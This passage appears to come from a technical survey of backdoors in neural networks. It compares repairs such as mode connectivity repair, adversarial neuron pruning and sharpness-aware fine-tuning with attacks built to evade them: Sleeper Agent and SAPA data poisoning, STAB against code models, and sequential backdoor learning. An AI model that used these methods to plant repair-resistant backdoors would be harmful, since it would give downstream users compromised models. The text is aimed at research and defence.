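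Straight lines between two networks' weights fail to stay at low loss partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves it to another point in weight space. Two networks can therefore do the same computation with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in the simple case of two linear layers with invertible weight matrices, the zero-loss weights form two disconnected pieces, but reordering the neurons of one network can always bring it into the same piece as another.

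### Training a curve on clean data

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, turned path-finding into a backdoor repair, now known as mode connectivity repair (MCR). The defender starts with two backdoored models of the same architecture, with weights w₁ and w₂, and joins them by a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

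The curve starts at w₁ when t = 0 and ends at w₂ when t = 1. In between, it bends towards θ, a third full set of weights and the only one that training changes. At each step the defender picks a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on a few clean examples and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. Over many steps this lowers the average clean loss along the curve. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is 2t(1 − t) times the ordinary gradient at φ(t), so points near the middle of the curve influence θ most. After training, the defender chooses a value of t and keeps the model φ(t).

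At t = 0.1 the weights are 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂, which is the first backdoored model moved 18% of the way to θ and 1% of the way to the second model.

The models at both ends of the curve have a working backdoor, but the models between them can lose it because θ is trained without triggered images. If the two networks implement the backdoor with different weights, mixing them weakens both versions. Mixing also hurts performance on clean images, but training θ restores it. The clean loss therefore stays low along the curve, while nothing in the training keeps the backdoor loss low.

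Zhao and colleagues offer a related explanation based on input gradients, which describe how the loss changes as the pixels change. The gradients of models along the curve stayed fairly similar to those of the end models on clean images, but differed more on triggered images. This confirms that the models behave differently from the end models on triggered images, but does not explain why.

### Results with two backdoored models

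The group trained two copies of VGG on the same poisoned version of CIFAR-10, in which a tenth of the images had a white block in the bottom right corner. The copies had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and attack success rates of 99.93% and 98%. The group took the clean images for the repair from the test set and measured results on 5,000 others. They ran a similar experiment with ResNet on SVHN, a collection of photographed digits.

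| Repair | CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images: accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-10, 50 clean images: accuracy / ASR | SVHN, 250 clean images: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the path | 88% / 1.1% | 63% / 2.5% | 89% / 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 89% / 63% |
| Pruning, then retraining | 88% / 43% | 81% / 82% | 91% / 92% |
| Training a new model | 50% / 0.4% | 20% / 2.1% | 34% / 2.2% |

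On CIFAR-10, the path removed the backdoor about as well as fine-tuning did and preserved more clean accuracy. On SVHN, the two had the same clean accuracy, but fine-tuning left most of the backdoor in place. Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images, measured against their true labels, followed much the same trend as the ordinary test error, so the repaired models had not simply replaced the attacker's label with another wrong one.

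It is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the path, because MCR used the weights of two models and fine-tuning used only one. Fine-tuning was also sensitive to step size. With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a large step removed the backdoor quickly but reduced clean accuracy, while a small step preserved accuracy but left the ASR at about 40%. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that fine-tuning alone can remove backdoors effectively.

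MCR has a similar setting, t, which the defender must choose without seeing the ASR. Zhao and colleagues suggest the point where clean accuracy is about six percentage points below the end model's. They suggest ten points if the defender has only a small clean sample and must estimate accuracy by cross-validation. The rule uses lost accuracy as a sign that the weights have moved far enough. Its thresholds come from the attacks the group tested, so a backdoor with a wider basin could survive at the chosen point.

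### One model, and an attacker who expects the repair

A defender usually has only one suspect model. For this case, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on 2,000 clean images and trained a curve from the original to the copy. When they used 250 clean images to train the curve, the attack failed on every triggered image at t = 0.25, though clean accuracy was lower than at the fine-tuned end. But the fine-tuned copy had already lost the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show that a path can remove a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. If the copy stays in the original's backdoor basin, the path may never leave that basin. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain MCR's failures this way.

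*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports tests of MCR with the same backdoored model at both ends, and then with a fine-tuned copy at one end, which worked no better. When the ends are identical, the formula reduces to w₁ + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w₁). This path runs straight from w₁ to a point halfway to θ and back, so MCR becomes little more than an unusual way to fine-tune.

Repair along a low-loss path also worked poorly against the more complex triggers introduced in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), which differ from image to image. Even at the best point on the path, the attack's failure rate was within 20 percentage points of the error rate on clean images.

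Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about MCR and trains a curve on poisoned data, adjusting both end models along with θ. The backdoor worked in every model on the attacker's curve, with a failure rate below 5%. The attacker then released only the two end models, and the defender trained a new curve between them on clean data.

The attack failed. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.27 had a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 3.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked, with 88% and 4.1%. The stretch of the path without a backdoor shrank from between t = 0.1 and 0.9 to between about 0.25 and 0.75. This could be because the backdoor basin around each end was wider or because the end models were closer together.

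The attacker's curve shows that backdoored models can also be connected by a path along which both clean and backdoor losses stay low. The defender's curve connects the same two models but takes a different route, because it is trained only for low clean loss. Low backdoor loss along one curve does not guarantee low backdoor loss a short distance away from it.

### Random noise and the target class

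As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights. The standard deviation for each weight was the absolute difference between its values in the two backdoored models, so the noise moved a model about as far in total as the distance between them. If the Bezier curve were straight, the point at t = 0.1 would be only a tenth of that distance from w₁, but on a strongly curved path it could be further.

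The noise greatly reduced the models' clean accuracy but did not stop the attack. On CIFAR-10, one noisy VGG model had a clean accuracy of 21% and an attack success rate of 97%, averaged over 50 runs. The other had 24% and 91%. This does not necessarily mean that the backdoor is more robust to noise than the rest of the network.

But a network that gives every image the attacker's label would have an ASR of 100%, even if the trigger had no effect. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because the dataset has ten equally common classes. The noisy ResNet models came close to both figures, with ASRs of 95% and 97% and clean accuracies of 12% and 10%.

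The noisy VGG model was slightly less broken. Even if it classified every image of the target class correctly, the other 11 points of its accuracy must have come from the remaining nine classes. In that case, it classified about 12% of the images in those nine classes correctly and could have given the target label to the other 88% without any trigger. The trigger could therefore have had only a small effect, despite the ASR of 97%.

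On SVHN, the noisy ResNet models had ASRs of 51% and 42%, with clean accuracies of 13% and 11%. These averages could arise if about half of the damaged networks gave every image the target label and the rest gave every image some other label.

The group also made 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored model and plotted their clean accuracy and ASR. Most had low accuracy and a high ASR, so a few odd runs are unlikely to explain the averages. The plots serve their intended purpose well, which is to show that random search will not find a repaired model. They cannot distinguish a robust backdoor from a general preference for the target class, which would require counting how often the copies assign the target label to clean images from other classes.

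Weaker noise is a better test. If clean accuracy falls only slightly, the model still labels most clean images correctly, so a general preference for the target class cannot explain a high ASR. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), noise lowered clean accuracy by 5%, and the ASR stayed at 98% or more in every model. These backdoors clearly survived, but the attackers had planted them by editing weights directly and had designed them to withstand noise.

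*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the same limit to another kind of directly planted backdoor. Across 16 pairs of source and target classes, the ASR after noise ranged from 55% to 100%. Some of these figures are weak evidence of whether the backdoor survived, because the triggers also fool models without a backdoor. A trigger that makes models classify cars as trucks succeeded 91% of the time on a clean model, 95% on the backdoored one and 93% after noise. The ship-to-truck trigger gives clearer evidence, since it succeeded 33% of the time on the clean model, 93% on the backdoored one and 85% after noise.

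Neither test used backdoors learned from poisoned data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also compares how models with learned and hand-planted backdoors misclassify images altered to cause mistakes. Models trained on poisoned data tended to mistake the altered images for the target class, while models with hand-planted backdoors did not. This makes a preference for the target class a more likely explanation for the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose backdoors came from poisoned training. The evidence is indirect, though, because that experiment added no noise to the weights.

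### What the noise implies about sharpness

The noise results need not contradict the claim that backdoored models sit in sharp minima, because the two findings concern different losses. Karim and colleagues measured the curvature of the clean loss, which is the loss on training images with their true labels. A high ASR after noise means that the backdoor loss, on triggered images with the attacker's label, is still fairly low. The noisy models have a high clean loss and probably a low backdoor loss, as one would expect if the clean loss is sharp and the backdoor loss is flat.

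However, a network can have a low backdoor loss without having a useful backdoor. A network that confidently gives every image the target label has a backdoor loss near zero, so the flat region of that loss can include networks that are useless as classifiers. An attacker needs a network in the smaller region where the clean loss is also low.

Random noise is also a weak test of sharpness. If each weight i receives independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ, the slope term averages out, and the expected rise in a loss is approximately

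½ Σ σᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. With the same σ for every weight, this is ½σ² times the trace. A loss can therefore have a very large λmax and still barely respond to noise.

Adding small noise to the weights could still test Karim and colleagues' claim. Their TrojanNet model had a trace about 55 times that of the honest model, so the same small amount of noise should raise its loss about 55 times as much. Zhao and colleagues used noise far too large for this approximation to hold.

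### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, replaced random noise with a search for the most damaging change. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and look for the values that raise the clean loss most:

max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε] of L_c((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

Every neuron has its own δ and ξ. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the search is much smaller than one over all weights.

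On CIFAR-10, two backdoored models made more errors on clean images than an honest model did at every budget ε. The backdoored models assigned the attacker's label to most of the images they misclassified, although none contained a trigger. The honest model's errors also favoured one class, but much less strongly.

At least under a worst-case perturbation, the drift to the target class comes from the backdoor rather than from that class being more common in training. The BadNets attack relabels images from other classes, which left 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. To test whether this imbalance caused the drift, Wu and Wang trained an honest model on a dataset with the same imbalance, using genuine extra images of the target class. Under perturbation it made about as many errors as the original honest model. A model with a different backdoor, trained on balanced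 classes, was more fragile and also drifted to the target class.

The proposed explanation is that the perturbation activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger. Suppose such a neuron has a weighted input of 1.0 on a clean image and a bias of −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so its output is zero. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron fires without the trigger. If both change by less than about 9%, its output stays at zero. The Hessian of the clean loss at the original weights would not reveal this neuron, because tiny perturbations don't change its output. The search can find it because it covers a wider range and starts from a random perturbation.

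This is also evidence that backdoored models are sharper on clean data. The objection about rescaling does not apply here, because each perturbation is proportional to the neuron's own weights and bias.

*CLIBE* (2024) extends the idea to text classifiers. It proves that, in a simplified two-layer network and under certain conditions, a small weight change can make a backdoored model assign the target label to ordinary text with high confidence, but that no comparably small change does this to a model without a backdoor.

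To repair a model, Wu and Wang give every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and minimise

a·L_c(m·w, b) + (1 − a)·max over δ, ξ of L_c((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where a balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to the perturbation. They then remove the neurons whose masks have become small, without any fine-tuning. With 500 clean images, the averages over six attacks were:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
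|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, smaller step | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, larger step | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| MCR | 86.3% | 16.3% |

In this comparison, MCR did worse than fine-tuning with the larger step on both measures. Adversarial pruning worked best overall, and its advantage grew when clean data were scarce. With only 50 clean images, it cut the ASR of a blended-image backdoor to 5.7% on average, while fine-tuning left the ASR at about 100%.

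A more thorough search did not always help. At a budget of 10%, increasing the search from one step to ten lowered the ASR of the blended-image backdoor after pruning from 65.19% to 0.90%. At a budget of 40%, the same increase raised it from 0.46% to 31.34%, even though the method pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang explain that under a large budget many neurons become sensitive, including ones unrelated to the backdoor. The change that does the most damage on clean images therefore only roughly indicates where the backdoor is.

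*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) also perturbs weights to raise the clean loss, but does so to expose a backdoor. A well-balanced perturbation lowers clean accuracy and leaves the attack success rate very high. As with random noise, some of that success rate may come from a bias toward the target class.

### Flatness in different directions

Suppose a backdoor loss has the curvature from the earlier example, with a λmax of 600 and a trace of 6,000 over ten million weights. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the steepest direction adds 3 to that loss, but a random move of the same length adds only about 0.000003 on average. To add 3, random noise would have to move the weights by 100, which is far too large for the approximation to be reliable.

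Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. If it moves the weights a distance of 0.1, with a tenth of the squared distance along the steepest direction, the loss rises by about 0.3 and the backdoor still works. Doubling the distance raises the increase to 1.2, which is enough to make the backdoor fail on a typical triggered image. If λmax were 20, movement along that direction would add only 0.04 at the doubled distance. Flatness can therefore make a large difference to whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, but almost none to whether it survives weak noise.

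For adversarial pruning, the prediction is less clear. The defender has no triggered images and can search only for directions in which the clean loss is steep, and the backdoor loss may not be steep in those directions. Pruning then sets all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, a change that can be much too large for the Hessian to describe. A flat backdoor loss protects the backdoor from pruning only if the loss stays flat over that whole distance, or if other neurons can produce the backdoor behavior in place of the pruned one.

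The same is true of MCR, whose curve between two models can pass through weights far from both. The attacker who prepared for MCR kept the backdoor loss low along an entire curve between the models, but the defender still found another curve on which the backdoor was gone.

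## Seeking flatness through poisoned data alone

The attacker who prepared for MCR trained both end models and could directly shape the backdoor loss between them. Many attackers can only leave altered images where a victim will collect them. The victim then trains a network from random initialization, with an architecture and settings the attacker does not know, so the attacker has to use the data alone to make the loss flat around the finished backdoor.

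### Choosing the images before the victim trains

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) showed that such an attacker can plant a backdoor without showing the trigger, a small colourful patch, to the victim's network during training. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of some training images from the target class and leaves their labels correct. The attacker wants the trained network to assign patched images from one other class, the source class, to the target class.

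Let δ stand for all the pixel changes and w(δ) for the weights that training on the changed data produces. The attacker's problem has two levels:

min over δ of L_b(w(δ)), where w(δ) minimises the training loss on the data changed by δ

The backdoor loss L_b here is computed on patched images of the source class, labelled with the target class. Solving the problem exactly would mean differentiating through a whole training run, so Souri and colleagues match gradients instead. They train their own network as a surrogate for the victim's, then adjust δ until the gradient of the loss on the altered images points in nearly the same direction as g_b, the gradient of L_b. If the angle between the two gradients is θ, a short training step of length s that lowers the loss on the altered images also lowers L_b by about s‖g_b‖cos θ, so the victim's own training installs the backdoor.

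The training set contains no patched images, so the training loss is not the mixed loss of a conventional attack, and the bound relating the curvature of the backdoor loss to that of the mixed loss no longer applies. A victim could reach a very flat minimum of the training loss at a point where the backdoor loss L_b is steep.

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the average ASR was 85.27% when the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18 networks with different random starts. It was 63.49% if the attacker did not periodically retrain the surrogate on the altered data. Images made with a single ResNet-18 were much less effective on other architectures, with an ASR of 29.10% on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11. Using four surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, raised these figures to 42.40% and 55.28%. The ASR fell to 69.75% when Souri and colleagues trained a ResNet-18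 victim on blends of pairs of images, a common way to improve accuracy.

### The backdoor loss at the worst nearby weights

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (SAPA), address this uncertainty about the victim's training. Ideally, the attacker would consider every network that a victim might end up with and minimise the highest backdoor loss among them. Nobody can list those networks, so the group replaces them with all the weights within a distance r of a surrogate trained on the altered data:

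min over δ of [ max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ r of L_b(w(δ) + v) ]

The inner maximum has the same form as in SAM, and the attacker approximates it the same way, by moving the weights a distance r along the gradient of L_b. The attacker then matches the gradient of the altered images to the gradient of L_b at the shifted weights.

Suppose two choices of δ take the surrogate to two different points, both with zero slope. At the first, L_b is 0.01 and its greatest curvature is 600. At the second, L_b is 0.1 and its greatest curvature is 20. Sleeper Agent's objective favours the first point. SAPA's objective favours the second, because it has the lower worst loss nearby. With r = 0.05, that loss is 0.01 + 0.75 = 0.76 near the first point and 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 near the second. These correspond to target probabilities of about 47% and 88%.

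As a function of the weights, L_b depends only on the patched images and the target label, so the altered images do not change its shape in either case. The attacker can only try to steer training towards a region where L_b is low and rises slowly.

A victim who trains with SAM adjusts weights to flatten the training loss on correctly labeled images. The SAPA attacker instead adjusts images, seeking flatness in the backdoor loss. He and colleagues point out that their objective concerns the attacker's loss and not the standard one. In their basic setting, the victim trains in the ordinary way.

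The word "sharpness" also covers more than curvature here. To second order, the loss at the shifted weights is

L_b + r‖g_b‖ + ½r² × (curvature of L_b along g_b)

In conventional backdoor training, the triggered images are in the training set, so training pushes the slope of L_b towards zero. Nothing in the SAPA victim's training does this directly. With r = 0.05, a slope of 2 adds 0.1 to the loss, while a curvature of 20 adds only 0.025. The attacker may therefore gain more from reducing the slope than from reducing the curvature. Making the backdoor more confident is one way to reduce the slope, because the gradient on a triggered image shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. A lower value of SAPA's objective could therefore reflect a stronger backdoor in a basin that is no wider.

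### Success rates without curvature measurements

He and colleagues tested the backdoor version of SAPA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, altering 1% of the training images. They compared it with earlier backdoor attacks, including Sleeper Agent, and found that the sharpness-aware objective made the attack more effective. They also varied the victim's architecture and training algorithm. When the victim trained with SAM, the backdoor still worked on roughly four-fifths or more of the triggered images.

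That last test is not evidence about FT-SAM, the repair that fine-tunes with SAM on clean data. The victim in SAPA's test trained on the altered images throughout, so every pass through the data reinforced the backdoor, whereas FT-SAM's clean sample contains none of those images.

Peng and colleagues later built their own version of SAPA for *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 99.97% with 1% of the images poisoned and 84.80% with 0.5%, and clean accuracy was about 94% in both cases. Their version used a radius of 0.01 instead of the original 0.05, and they list SAPA among the attacks that change labels, although the original keeps them. The high success rates are therefore encouraging for the attacker but don't replicate the original result.

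The claim that the victim's weights lie in a flatter part of the backdoor loss is mostly an assumption. He and colleagues plot the loss landscape on the examples the attack is meant to misclassify, but report no Hessian eigenvalues. Such a plot covers only one or two directions out of millions, so it could look flat even if L_b had a very large λmax, as long as it left out the steepest directions.

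A master's dissertation, *Sharpness Aware Data Poisoning Leads to Flatter Minima that Generalize Better* (Murphy, 2025), gives a reason for caution. Murphy altered an entire training set by gradient matching so that ordinary gradients on it would imitate those of SAM. The purpose was benign, and the work concerned the clean loss. On handwritten digits, a small network trained on the altered images did better on held-out data than one trained on the originals. But the two networks had similar Hessian eigenvalues, and on the straight line between them the loss rose slightly faster near the network trained on altered data.

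Murphy also found a likely reason. Each round of changes to the images brought the gradients close to SAM's at the current weights, but later rounds undid the match at weights from earlier in training. By the end, the match at those earlier weights was worse than with unaltered images. SAPA also has to influence a whole training run through one fixed set of images, so it could have the same problem. These measurements come from a very small network with no backdoor, but they show that gradient matching can improve a model's performance without flattening its minimum.

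### A flat surrogate for code models

In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use flatness at an earlier stage. Their attack, STAB, targets models that suggest function names or summarize code. The trigger is a set of new variable names chosen to suit each piece of code. The attacker puts the renamed code, paired with a chosen output, in public repositories. A victim then mixes some of it into training data collected elsewhere.

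To choose the names, the attacker first trains a surrogate with SAM on public code, which flattens the surrogate's ordinary loss before there is any backdoor. The attacker then searches for names that make the surrogate produce the chosen output, while keeping each variable's name consistent and distinct. Chang and colleagues argue that a surrogate in a flat region relies on general patterns in code, so names that fool it should also work on a victim with different data.

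| Use of SAM's inner maximum | Loss it applies to | Weights around which it applies | What the method adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim trains with SAM | Training loss | The victim's | The victim's weights |
| SAPA | Backdoor loss | A surrogate's, after training on altered images | Training images |
| STAB | Ordinary loss on public code | A surrogate's, before the attack | The surrogate's weights |

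The results support the claim about transfer. One experiment compared STAB with AFRAIDOOR, an earlier attack that also renames variables but uses an ordinarily trained surrogate to choose each name separately. The victim was PLBART, a pre-trained code model that the group fine-tuned to predict function names in the Py150 dataset. With a surrogate trained on the same dataset, STAB's ASR was 77.19% and AFRAIDOOR's was 76.48%. With a surrogate trained on a different collection of Python packages, STAB's ASR fell only to 76.62%, while AFRAIDOOR's fell to 63.31%.

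STAB differs from AFRAIDOOR in more than its use of SAM, so Chang and colleagues also tested STAB without SAM. Removing SAM lowered the ASR by 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points across two tasks and three victim datasets, or about half to nine-tenths of STAB's lead over AFRAIDOOR. These figures are averages over three surrogate datasets, including the victim's own, so SAM's benefit may be larger when the surrogate and victim datasets differ. Too large a SAM radius reduced attack success, and the researchers think this is because the triggers become too varied for the victim to learn a consistent association.

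None of this shows that the victim's backdoor lies in a flat basin. The victim starts from different weights, usually has a different architecture, and does not train with SAM. Chang and colleagues do not measure the curvature of either network. They report an average ASR of 73.2% "after defense", but that defence looks for suspicious words in the code and does not change the model's weights.

### Surviving retraining and surviving repair

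SAPA and STAB both aim for robustness to retraining, meaning that the same poisoned data should produce a working backdoor in many different training runs. Robustness to repair means that a backdoor already in a network still works after a defender changes the weights. Retraining starts from new weights and moves them a long way, but the poisoned examples are present throughout. A typical repair starts from the backdoored weights and moves them a shorter distance, with no poisoned examples to maintain the backdoor.

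A backdoor can have either property without the other. The visible patch of a conventional attack takes hold in repeated training runs because the data pair it directly with the target label, yet fine-tuning nearly erased Pham and colleagues' patch backdoor. Some backdoors planted by editing weights survive noise added to the weights, but training a new network on the same data would not reproduce them, because the data contain no trace of them.

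SAPA might still help against repair, because its objective puts a ceiling on the backdoor loss at every point within r of the surrogate's weights. If the victim's weights had the same property, the ceiling would hold for any repair that moves them by less than r, even in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the ceiling were 0.2, a typical triggered image would keep a target probability of about 82%.

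The protection weakens quickly outside that radius. Suppose L_b is at a minimum and its greatest curvature is 8. Within a radius of 0.05, the loss can rise by only 0.01. A repair that moves the weights ten times as far could raise it by 1, which would lower the target's probability from nearly 100% to about 37%. SAPA's objective places no limit on the loss at that distance.

A more basic problem is that the victim's weights may lie outside the region that the attacker flattened around the surrogate's weights. Two networks trained from different random starts are usually much further apart in weight space than the small radii used in these attacks. Part of that distance comes from the order of the neurons, which doesn't matter here because reordering the surrogate's neurons only permutes the coordinates of weight space and leaves all distances and Hessian eigenvalues unchanged. A victim close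 to some reordered copy of the surrogate would therefore have a similarly flat backdoor loss. But nobody has shown that SAPA's victims are that close, and a victim with a different architecture doesn't share the surrogate's weight space. An attacker who controls the training avoids this problem, because the weights they flatten are the ones the defender receives.

The data could also produce both kinds of robustness without any flattening. SAPA's altered images keep their correct labels, so the network may learn to connect the patch with features it also uses to recognise the target class. Other networks would probably learn the same features, which would help the attack transfer, and clean fine-tuning would tend to preserve them. The sample-specific attack of Wang and colleagues shows that changing only the triggers can greatly alter how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

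He and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or pruning as a repair for their backdoor. Peng and colleagues did, using their own version of the backdoor, and FT-SAM removed it at a poisoning rate of 5% but not at 1%. Their tests do not include Sleeper Agent, which uses the same kind of altered images without the sharpness-aware step, and they do not measure the curvature of the backdoor loss. It is therefore unknown how much of SAPA's resistance to repair, where it has any, comes from seeking flatness. Training some victim models on SAPA's data and others on Sleeper Agent's, measuring the backdoor loss around each model's weights, and then repairing them all would answer the question.

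## Sequential backdoor learning

An attacker who trains the model can shape the loss around the weights that the defender will receive. Pham and colleagues designed sequential backdoor learning (SBL) for this situation. It uses methods from continual learning that are meant to reduce forgetting. The old task is training on the usual mixture of clean and triggered images, and the new task is the fine-tuning on clean images that a defender might do. Before releasing the model, the attacker puts it through a mild version of this repair, under conditions that let the backdoor survive.

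### The two stages

The first stage is conventional backdoor training with SAM. It lowers the worst mixed loss within a radius of 0.05 of the current weights and ends at weights w₀. The second stage starts from w₀ and trains on a separate set of clean images, with steps a tenth as large. It minimises

L_c(w) + R(w, w₀)

where R is a penalty for leaving the first solution. The attacker releases the resulting weights, w₁. SAM acts only in the first stage and only on the mixed loss, so nothing in the second stage rewards flatness.

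Pham and colleagues tried four versions of the second stage. The simplest, which they call naive, has no penalty and relies only on small steps.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the penalty Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)², where Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters for the model's outputs. The FIP repair uses the same kind of penalty but computes Fᵢ on clean data. The SBL attacker computes Fᵢ on the mixed data, so the attacker's penalty also discourages changes to the weights that matter for triggered images.

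Anchoring penalises changes in the scores that the model gives each class on clean images, and uses no triggered images. The printed formula adds up signed differences, which could cancel, so a square or an absolute value is probably missing.

A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, replaces the penalty with a rule about direction. The attacker stores 512 images from the mixed set and, at each step, computes the gradient m of the loss on 128 of them. If the clean gradient g points against m, so that g·m is negative, the attacker uses

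g − (g·m / m·m) m

instead of g. With g = (3, −1) and m = (0, 2), for example, g·m is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). A short step along it leaves the loss on the stored images unchanged. If the attacker picks those images at random, only about a tenth of them contain the trigger, so the rule mostly protects performance on clean images.

### Attention distillation and the other repairs

Pham and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 10,000 training images. They used 85% of the training images for the first stage, 10% for the second and 5% for the defender. The conventional models trained on the first two portions together, so both kinds of model saw the same images. Besides the coloured patch, they used three other triggers: a blended picture, a pattern of sine-wave stripes, and a trigger generated separately for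 each image.

The defender tried four repairs. Two were ordinary fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with step sizes of 0.005 and 0.01. Another was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes with SAM, at a step size of 0.005.

The fourth was neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender first fine-tunes one copy on clean images and calls it the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra term in its loss that makes its attention maps resemble the teacher's. A layer of an image network outputs a stack of grids, one per channel. Its attention map is a single grid, made by adding up the squared activations of all channels at each position. With A_T and A_S as the maps of the teacher and the student, the extra term for one layer is

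‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

Dividing by the norms removes the overall strength of the activations, so only their pattern counts. *Neural Attention Distillation* reports that its method reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% after plain fine-tuning. However, the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the same backdoored model, so if fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the teacher, distillation is unlikely to remove it from the student.

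Pham and colleagues used milder settings than the inventors of these repairs. They ran NAD at a step size of 0.01, whereas the original started at 0.1 and reduced it during training. They ran FT-SAM for 50 epochs with a radius of 0.05, while Zhu and colleagues used 100 epochs, twice the step size and a radius of 2. Zhu and colleagues measure the radius relative to the size of each weight, and Pham and colleagues appear to have used plain SAM, so the radii may not be in the same units. After the milder FT-SAM, the conventional blended-picture backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 33.13%, compared with 4.91% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

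### Results on three datasets

Even so, the milder repairs worked on most conventional backdoors. For every trigger on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, at least one of the four brought the ASR below 9%. None of them brought an SBL model's ASR below 95% on either dataset, whichever version of the second stage the attacker used. Before repair, the SBL models' clean accuracy was about the same as that of the conventional models, or slightly higher.

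The backdoors were less persistent on ImageNet-10. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, rounded to whole percentages, for the conventional models and SBL with EWC.

| Model | No repair | SGD 0.005 | SGD 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, conventional | 90 / 99 | 73 / 7 | 51 / 10 | 41 / 5 | 37 / 7 |
| Patch, SBL | 89 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 85 / 77 | 74 / 74 | 84 / 86 |
| Blended, conventional | 89 / 100 | 72 / 3 | 59 / 7 | 45 / 13 | 66 / 1 |
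| Blended, SBL | 88 / 97 | 86 / 82 | 82 / 74 | 76 / 73 | 83 / 47 |

The lowest ASR for any SBL model was 36.41%, for the blended picture after FT-SAM with no penalty in the second stage. A backdoor with that rate is far from reliable, but it would still be a danger to a defender who assumed that the repair had worked.

Pham and colleagues credit the flat minima found by SBL for the backdoor's persistence on ImageNet-10. But the repairs that removed the conventional backdoors also badly damaged the conventional models. The defender had only about 500 images, and fine-tuning on them at the larger step size cut clean accuracy from 90% to 51%, while the SBL model lost only four points. SBL therefore made the whole model harder to disturb, not just the backdoor, possibly because its losses were flatter or because fine-tuning moved its weights less.

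SBL also worked on VGG-16 and the lighter ResNet-20, with an ASR of at least 88.77% after repair on both. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the images, the patch backdoor's ASR was at least 99.8% after every repair tested. At that poisoning rate, a flat mixed loss puts only a loose limit on the backdoor's curvature. The backdoor's survival suggests that its curvature was well below that limit, or that repair did not move the weights far enough for the curvature to matter.

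Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SBL to resist fine-tuning and tested it mainly against that. They expect it to preserve the original attack's resistance to other defences, but the only other defence they tried was pruning filters from the last layer. SBL models generally withstood this better than conventional ones. SBL also requires the attacker to have full control over training. They leave to future work a version for attackers who can only poison data, and they advise users to get models from reputable providers or take part in the training themselves.

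### SAM and the sequence, separately and together

SBL differs from conventional training in using both SAM and a second stage. To separate their effects, Pham and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with the patch trigger in all four combinations. The sequence in this comparison used EWC. The ASR after each repair was:

| Training | SGD 0.005 | SGD 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
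| Conventional, with SAM | 28.60% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
| Sequence, without SAM | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Sequence, with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sequential training alone protects the backdoor well against fine-tuning with small steps, partly against NAD and fine-tuning with larger steps, and hardly at all against FT-SAM. SAM alone protects it against FT-SAM but little else. When the two are combined, the backdoor survives all of these defenses.

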